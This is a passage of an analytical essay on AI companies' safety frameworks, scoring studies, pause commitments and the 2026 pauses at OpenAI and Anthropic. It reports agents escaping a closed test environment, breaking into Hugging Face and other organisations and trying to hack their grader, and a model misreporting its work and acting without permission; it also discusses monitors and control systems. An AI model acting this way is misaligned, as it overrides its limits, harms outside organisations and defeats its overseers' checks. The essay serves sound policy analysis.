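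Some of these scores are out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that SaferAI scored. Google DeepMind and Meta replaced theirs in April, and xAI has replaced its August 2025 version twice. Of the five leading companies, only OpenAI still seems to use the version that SaferAI scored.

### The rule behind the scoring

The criteria come from a 2025 risk management model by Campos and others that borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company using it starts by setting a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, preferably stated as a probability and an amount of harm. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

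Nobody can measure that chance directly before a release, so the company picks two indicators to measure instead. One is a sign of risk, usually the model's score on a test of a dangerous ability. The other is a sign that the safeguards work, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards have to meet a threshold of their own. If they can't, the company pauses development or deployment until they do. It should also explain in advance why safeguards that meet their threshold would keep the risk within its tolerance.

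Setting thresholds for safeguards as well as for risk is stricter than an ordinary if-then commitment because the safeguards must also pass a test. None of the twelve frameworks scored more than 10 percent for setting numerical thresholds for misuse safeguards, and eight scored 10 percent or less for setting numerical risk thresholds. No company fully stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, so even a company with good tests couldn't show that passing them was enough.

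### One complete rule

A hypothetical company could write such a rule for cyberattacks, using the 1 percent tolerance above. It guesses that 20 criminal groups a year would seriously try to misuse a model that can break into well-defended networks, and that without safeguards each group would have a 1 percent chance of causing more than $500 million in damage. The chance of at least one such attack would then be about 18 percent a year. Safeguards would have to stop at least 19 in 20 groups to bring that down to 1 percent.

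The company can test this by hiring people to act as the criminals. If the safeguards let through one group in 20, 59 independent teams would all fail just under 5 percent of the time. So if 59 teams try and none succeeds, the company can be fairly confident that the safeguards are good enough.

| What can be vague | The invented company's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | We treat a model as dangerous if it breaks into at least 4 of 40 simulated networks, or if we have not finished the test. |
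| Safeguard | 59 outside teams each spend two weeks trying to make the product help with such a break-in. All of them must fail. |
| Action | Until then we do not release the model, only safety staff may use it, and we stop any training that would make it or a successor more capable. |
| Timing | We run the network test before anyone outside the test team uses the model. The limits apply from that moment. We repeat the safeguard test every six months after release, and withdraw the model within 24 hours if it fails. |
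| Decider | The head of safety declares both results in writing. Only a two-thirds vote of the board can overrule her, and the board publishes its reasons within a week. |
| Escape clause | We may release the model early if an outside tester confirms that a competitor sells an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. We announce this a month beforehand, and the limits on training stay. |

An outsider with access to the records could check whether the company had followed every part of this rule, but it could still be a bad rule. Safeguards that stop 99 groups in 100 are five times better than the company needs, yet at least one of the 59 teams would get past them about 45 percent of the time, and the company would pause needlessly. Hiring 93 teams and allowing one success would give the same assurance and cut the chance of a needless pause to about 24 percent, but it would take a lot of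 testing.

The number of teams needed also depends heavily on the guesses. If 40 groups would try instead of 20, the company needs 119 teams. If it wants the yearly risk down to one in 1,000, it needs nearly 600. Real teams wouldn't be fully independent either, since they read the same research and try similar tricks.

A 1 percent risk each year comes to nearly 10 percent over a decade, and few companies would want to publish that. But a company that publishes no figure still accepts some level of risk. As Stelling and colleagues point out, it sets that level through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can't easily examine it. This seems to me the best argument for writing the number down, even if it is mostly a guess.

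### What the companies promise about pausing

METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues set a stricter standard: a commitment to pause whenever the safeguards can't pass their test, a way of pausing before the risk becomes unacceptable, and a procedure for withdrawing a model that is already in use. No company got more than half marks.

OpenAI scored 50 percent. The reviewers credited its clear instruction to halt development at Critical, but objected that OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards a Critical model needs, not prove that they work. They also noted that the halt starts only after a model passes the threshold, so a dangerous model could exist for some time before anyone detected it. Both weaknesses mattered when Astra reached Critical.

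Google DeepMind scored 10 percent. Its framework made release depend on internal approval of the safety case, which implies that Google would hold back a model that failed. The reviewers wanted the framework to say so explicitly, because a company under pressure can dispute an implied commitment more easily than a written one.

Anthropic, Meta and xAI also got 50 percent. Anthropic and Meta have since withdrawn or softened their promises, so both would probably score lower today. xAI's mark is harder to understand. It had said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which is the sort of phrase the reviewers say they mark down.

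### Who can say no

The companies scored higher on decision-making than the reviewers' complaint about unclear decision-makers would suggest. Ten of the twelve got at least 50 percent for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, the best result in that part of the study.

Most frameworks lack someone who can stop the people in charge. Seven companies scored 10 percent or less for having anyone who can challenge management on risk. Only Anthropic scored well for a senior risk officer, and only G42 for a standing risk committee of managers. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25 percent for a board committee that oversees risk decisions. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic promised a yearly outside review, but of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would check whether the company had followed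 its own procedures, not whether the model was safe.

### Competitors, and wording that got weaker

Four of the five leading companies tied some of their obligations to what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues score this lower because they think a company's safeguards should depend on its own risk tolerance. They also mention the Frontier Model Forum's worry about fixed standards that rivals ignore. OpenAI's first framework and version 2.0 of Google's had no such clause, but both companies added one in 2025. Meta has since largely moved away from such clauses.

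Google removed other details between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 gave doubling as an example of AI research "substantially accelerating", and named 2020–2024 as the baseline. Version 3.0 compares progress only with "historical rates". If Google had kept the example, an outsider could have asked whether the acceleration Kavukcuoglu described amounted to a doubling. Version 2.0 also named three councils that might review a model, and version 3.0 replaced them with the "appropriate governance function".

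xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places between February and August 2025. It had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and then wrote that it "may notify" them. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The reviewers add, citing AI Lab Watch, that xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber skills when it came out in July, and that the final framework a month later left them out. That looks bad, although it doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

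Companies can have good reasons for such edits. A threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, or a company may simplify its public text while keeping a stricter internal one. The reviewers complain that neither Google nor xAI explained its edits well enough for outsiders to tell whether it had such a reason. They contrast this with Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which came with a long public justification. But Anthropic also gave up more than Google or xAI did, so a good explanation doesn't mean that a change is small.

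### What OpenAI's framework lets its leaders do

A company can score well for having an advisory committee even if its leaders may ignore the committee. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), by Coggins and colleagues, examines this problem more closely using affordance analysis, a method for studying what a thing makes possible or likely for the people who use it. A flat plate on a door, for instance, encourages people to push. Applied to a policy, the method sorts actions by whether the text allows, encourages, requests or demands them.

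Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's framework with a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that the framework requests systematic testing for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI self-improvement. It requests only research on models "going 'rogue'" and on nuclear and radiological weapons. It demands neither research nor testing for any risk. They also found that it allows the chief executive to override every safety recommendation.

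OpenAI wrote the framework for severe harms, and a general catalogue contains many risks that aren't severe by its definition, which weakens the complaint about coverage. The analysis also says the framework encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities, and gives o1 as an example. But OpenAI released o1 in 2024, under an earlier framework with different ratings, so the example is weak evidence about the 2025 text.

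The point about the chief executive is stronger. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent for the same advisory group and 90 percent for a board committee that can review decisions. Both assessments can be right, because one is about whether the group exists and the other is about whether anyone has to follow its advice. The board can reverse a decision, but a model may already be in use by then.

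Someone in any company has to make the final decision, so removing the override altogether isn't realistic. OpenAI could promise to announce every decision that goes against the group's advice. Without such a promise, a law requiring OpenAI to follow its framework may not help much, since the framework arguably allows a leader to overrule the group.

### The latest safety index

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is broader and more recent. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, only four of which concern safety frameworks.

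| Company | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Anthropic got the best grade for its framework more than three months after it withdrew its promise to pause. The reviewers themselves said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A framework can still get a high grade if the rest of it is good or if other companies' frameworks are worse.

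The Future of Life Institute found that the five American companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker, much the same gaps SaferAI found in the earlier versions. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its grades don't reflect xAI's framework of 30 June or anything that happened with Astra.

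When SaferAI did its study, the companies at the bottom of the index hadn't published even a vague framework. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had promised in Seoul to publish one but hadn't done so. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed the Seoul commitments.

### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI scored written promises, which companies may not keep. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Companies are also sometimes more careful than their written promises require. The Future of Life Institute considers stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

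Like other checklists, this one doesn't measure whether a promise is any good. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company gets credit even for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, and say they would need internal documents to judge the promises better.

Small differences in the ranking mean very little. Under the study's weights, the criterion on pausing is worth 3.25 points out of 100. If the reviewers had given Google DeepMind 50 percent on it instead of 10, Google would have gained 1.3 points and overtaken Meta. If Anthropic had got nothing for its promise to pause, it would have lost about 1.6 points and fallen behind OpenAI. For someone who cares mainly about whether a company would stop, the score on that criterion is more useful than the total.

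The reviewers checked one another's scores, but some inconsistencies remain. In their summary, they praise Meta for defining its risk thresholds more clearly in numbers, but in the detailed scores they give it 0 percent for numerical thresholds. They also praise Google DeepMind for its three councils, but report elsewhere that it had removed them from its framework. The reviewers published their reasons, so readers can find such problems and disagree.

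It is unclear whether AI companies should have to meet this standard. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from decades of records, but nobody has comparable records on criminals using advanced AI, so the invented company above had to guess how many groups would try. The reviewers call their standard "aspirational" and accept that some of the methods it needs may not exist yet. They also agree that flexible wording may suit a company that is still learning how to manage these risks, but they object to treating such a document as something outsiders can hold the company to.

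Campos had argued for numerical risk limits long before the study, and a framework written by someone who shared Karnofsky's doubts about rigid rules would score badly on many of the study's criteria, which is a reason to be careful with the totals. This matters less for the criteria on responsibility and oversight, because a company can appoint a risk officer, let an auditor in and explain changes to its framework without knowing how to quantify catastrophic risk. These are also the criteria on which the twelve companies fall furthest short of one another's best practice. The median score is 20 percent, and a company that copied the best wording from the twelve frameworks would get 75.

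## The pauses of 2026 and the rules proposed after them

None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored got more than half marks for promising to pause, but OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work several times in 2026. OpenAI's August measures on Astra concerned a capability threshold. Most of the other pauses came after a model did something nobody had asked it to do. The frameworks barely cover such behavior, because their thresholds mostly describe what a model can do.

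### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long series of actions by themselves, left a closed cybersecurity test environment and broke into Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. In September Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework.

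OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later restored a more limited way of running code and assessed each piece of work before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of projects were still waiting for more secure environments. The pause did not depend on a model crossing a threshold, and OpenAI judged for itself when a project was safe enough to restart. OpenAI had earlier paused its staff's use of a model built for long-running tasks. The Codex dispute was also about staff use, so whether the framework required that earlier pause may depend on the same disputed row.

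Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three unnamed organisations. It halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both promises to delay in its policy concern models over the AI research threshold. Anthropic had not yet found that any of its models had crossed that threshold, so neither promise applied. But since April the policy had also said that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances.

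### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access from an environment the company had closed off, and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, which describes the pause as OpenAI's second in three months.

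OpenAI's framework may have required this pause. While the company develops a model at Critical, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a model reaching the internet from a closed environment is decent evidence that they don't. But that argument holds only if the model was at Critical and inadequate safeguards oblige the company to stop work rather than repair them as it goes. OpenAI described the pause as its own decision. In November it cited the pause as an example of major safety decisions it makes without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Press accounts attribute the decision to the company and not to any one person, so it isn't clear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it.

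### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with that training still stopped, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have been its next leading model. It said that the pause didn't cover this model and that it had cancelled the release for different reasons. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

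OpenAI stopped only the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It hoped to use the same base model, the version from before the later stages of training, for further reinforcement learning and for future GPT-6 models, so there was no condition under which it would release Astra itself. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed Astra among models the company holds back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards", which sounds more like a postponement.

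None of the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework covers lying to users or exceeding instructions. The framework could still have supported the decision, because a successor to Astra would probably be at Critical in cybersecurity too, and would need safeguards against its own misbehaviour. Sam Altman gave a simpler explanation on television, saying that the decision was made in the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users.

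### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's delay to its next model, from November to January, was not prompted by an incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the delay covers pretraining, the initial stage, and will last at least six weeks. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Mathur reports that Anthropic had raised the standard it must meet before training the next generation of models, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and set up restricted computing clusters that make the weights harder to steal.

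This timing is better than that of most security promises in the frameworks, because the protection should be ready before there are any weights to steal. But "satisfied" is Anthropic's own word for the test, and its policy's promises to delay didn't require any of this.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after Hugging Face | Use of its most capable models in research systems with code execution or internet tools | Differed by project | No threshold covers it |
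| Anthropic, from July | External cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training | No |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Possibly, if the model was at Critical |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Release | Permanently for this version, as first announced | Possibly, if the model was at Critical |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | No |

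### Whether any of the pauses were unnecessary

The September stop is the most likely candidate. The model's access was limited, a person was looking at the alert within 18 minutes, and OpenAI could have ended that one training run and let the others continue. But the other runs may have had the same weakness. A company that has just found one gap in its research systems can't assume there are no others, and the obvious way to check is to pause the runs while it investigates.

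To judge the pause, an outsider would need to know how many other runs had the same weakness and how much the 11 days cost. OpenAI calls the cost "real" but gives no figure. The 11 days seem a small loss if every run was exposed, but if only one was, OpenAI may have stopped dozens of projects for a fault it could have fixed in an afternoon. The public evidence doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

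The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to judge, at least if OpenAI's tests were right. Few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work, so OpenAI probably gave up less than the headlines implied, and it kept the base model. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a popular model that its safety staff feared.

It is hard to tell what Anthropic's six-week pause will achieve. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems, but it could have fixed many of them while training continued. Investors don't seem to have thought the delay ruinous, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although share prices move for many reasons.

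A pause also achieves less if competitors keep going. In September, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond to OpenAI's restraint by not releasing a new model at the level of Opus or Mythos until about the end of the year, unless someone caught up with Anthropic first. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, after Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* mentions a Washington Post report that leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had kept releasing advanced models despite their public calls to slow down.

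### Whether anyone missed a warning

OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the records of the July incident. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their closed environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Under the rule OpenAI described in August, staff must pause the activity if they can't confirm within another half hour that an alarm is false. With both in place, OpenAI would probably have stopped the agents about an hour after they got out, more than a day before the breach.

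This replay is the best evidence so far that a written trigger could have prevented harm. But OpenAI built the system in response to the incident and then tested it on that same incident, so the replay doesn't show how well the system would detect a different kind of attack or how often it raises false alarms. A rule about alarms would also have been useless in July without a monitor to raise them.

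There were other warnings. In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its cyber skills, according to KTVU's list of incidents. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Meta reported a similar incident in August. If the companies had all promised to stop any test in which a model attacks an outside system without instructions, and to tell one another within 48 hours, OpenAI might have heard about Gemini about two months before its own agents reached Hugging Face. It might then have tightened its research systems earlier.

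That depends on when Google noticed, which isn't clear from the public account. Anthropic learned of Claude's three break-ins by reviewing its records, which suggests that nobody had spotted them at the time. If so, these were mostly failures to look. The evidence includes no case in which a manager overruled an employee who had raised the alarm before July, which is what critics of vague wording fear most. With GPT-6.1 Astra, researchers raised concerns and the company acted on them, although no written threshold required it to.

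### OpenAI's rules for its own training

OpenAI published guidelines in late September on what a safety case for training should contain. They cover only reinforcement learning, during which models often learn to cheat. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes measures for training models to behave as intended, containing them, and monitoring them. For example, developers should review training data by hand as well as with agents, penalise models that exploit their test environment, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The monitoring system should be able to alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before it does harm.

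The safeguards here are more specific than in most frameworks, and "pause the affected run" is a clear action. The trigger is less clear. OpenAI wants developers to track whether a model can tell that someone is testing it, and to set thresholds that block further work, but the reported guidelines give no values. The largest gap is that OpenAI has not yet codified these practices. It says it is still working on a framework that would do so, and it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to assess than aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the plan would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI implemented all of it.

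OpenAI has since put some of it into practice. According to The Insider, any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case. OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room, which can halt any such task within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Each model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. If Control Room breaks down, models covered by this rule get no permission until it is working again. This is a sound default because a fault causes a short pause instead of leaving a model unsupervised.

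In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and release. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. In the first stage, OpenAI relies mainly on closed environments and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. It also considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. This easily passes the British government's test of precision, because any two people with access to the systems could agree on whether a model had live internet access.

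When staff use a model, it has much wider access, including to the internet and to the company's code and messages. In February, OpenAI checked its staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact, and said that this safeguard would not be enough for a report on internal use. It has since strengthened the safeguard, and now monitors all internal use in which a model has tools.

The reviews are defined much more loosely than the process around them. At each stage OpenAI asks whether its protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access, and it says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. The Preparedness Framework, however, makes the group responsible for recommending safeguards. The November post may only be summarising that process, but read literally, it allows a model to pass from one stage to the next without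 the group seeing the case. OpenAI could remove the doubt by replacing "may" with "must" for any model at High or Critical.

### A limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed rules for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligent system may become, and said developers should show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to an essay of 22 November by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on how to measure progress and how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

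OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If the probabilities it assigns to the pieces that actually come next have a geometric mean of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model assigns those pieces higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

A perplexity threshold has an advantage over the tests in existing frameworks. A company can measure perplexity repeatedly during training with little compute, and can often predict it, so it could stop before the model reaches the threshold. A laboratory trial with volunteers can begin only once the possibly dangerous model exists.

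The figures are hard to compare, however. Suppose one company's model divides a passage into 10 pieces and has a perplexity of 8, while another's divides the same passage into 15 smaller pieces and has a perplexity of 4. Both models give the whole passage the same probability, about one in a billion (8¹⁰ = 4¹⁵), so they are equally good at predicting it, but only the second would have crossed a threshold set at a perplexity of 5. Companies could correct for this by counting characters instead of pieces and agreeing on a secret set of texts, but somebody would have to choose the texts and run the test.

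Pachocki accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values, and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI has published its own progress on the measure, but the values come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

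The second weakness matters more for the incidents of 2026. OpenAI planned to reuse the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra, so it presumably thought the problem came from the later training. A limit on the perplexity of base models would apply equally to the version it shelved and to a well-behaved successor built on the same base.

OpenAI does not give a value for any threshold. It wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on how well developers can monitor a model, because more capable models have proved harder to monitor. This is sensible, but the criteria need a pass mark. Astra would fail a rule based on OpenAI's test of secret underperformance, where the monitor missed most cases, but pass one based on the test with planted targets, where a monitor that also saw the model's actions missed none.

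InfoCom notes that OpenAI also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, but OpenAI does not say whose confidence counts. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title as the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of what the proposal obliges anyone to do today, but it is too harsh on the structure, which would rightly require the company to prove its safeguards before the model advances. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

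One sentence in the proposal makes no exception for competitors. OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future by building it, and asks every leading laboratory to commit to the same. The sentence firmly rules out building superintelligence in that case, but a company could always deny that its own way of building it gives up control.

### Amodei's law

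Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would help with this, since some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

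Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November, a few hours before OpenAI's proposal. It outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), and pacing. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess their risks before they begin training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable.

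Under Amodei's outline, regulators would decide instead of the company, whereas OpenAI's outline doesn't specify who decides. Amodei's also covers training, internal use and release separately. Otherwise it is as vague as the frameworks. Regulators would block models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without "corresponding improvements in safety and security", but the reports of his plan don't specify the thresholds or the improvements. Anthropic withdrew a similar promise in February because it didn't want to be the only company bound by one, so asking for a law that binds every company is at least consistent with that reason.

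| What can be vague | OpenAI's training rules, September to November | OpenAI's proposal of 30 November | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Alerts about a single run; blocking thresholds without values | A series of thresholds without values | "Certain capability thresholds" |
| Safeguard | Many specific measures, which must be "sufficient" together | Good enough monitoring, with no pass mark | "Corresponding improvements" |
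| Action | Pause the affected run; no new stage without a review | No progress past the threshold | Block training, internal use or release |
| Timing | Within minutes for alerts; before each new stage | Before each threshold | Before training or internal use begins |
| Decider | Staff on call for alerts; the advisory group "may" review stages | Left open | Regulators |
| Escape clause | The safety-case guidelines are an aspiration | Limits rise with confidence | Regulators may block a model but need not |

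A speed limit would have the same problem as Anthropic's own AI research threshold. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was so uncertain that a regulator who banned more than doubling the pace couldn't have told whether the company had broken the limit. OpenAI is no more exact about the same danger. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as writing that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely".

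Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supports most of the outline but doubts that it would force a company to do much. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game, and cites Anthropic's separate compliance framework as a reason for doubt. Compulsory tests have the same weakness unless a bad result has consequences. He also thinks the promise of employee-like access has already been weakened, because companies have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying to arrange.

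He is equally unconvinced by Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Amodei doesn't explain what would change his mind, so this if-then commitment has a clear action but almost no trigger.

### Opposition to slowing down

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's first essay, so the most direct opposition came from governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development through technological barriers and to preserve American dominance. Alberto also mentions readers who took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. The objections from Trump and the Global Times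 are hard to reconcile, since Trump thinks a slowdown would make America lose its lead and the Global Times thinks it would protect that lead.

The leading companies also object to stopping altogether. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the technology has great benefits. OpenAI argues that commercial competition gives people more choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. It wants common standards so that a careful company doesn't fall behind its competitors, and cites the cost of its September pause as a reason. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. That body could eventually supply some of the missing numbers.

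Amodei's own figures partly support Trump's objection. He says Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so if China kept going, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. In September, however, he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A delay that long would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back.
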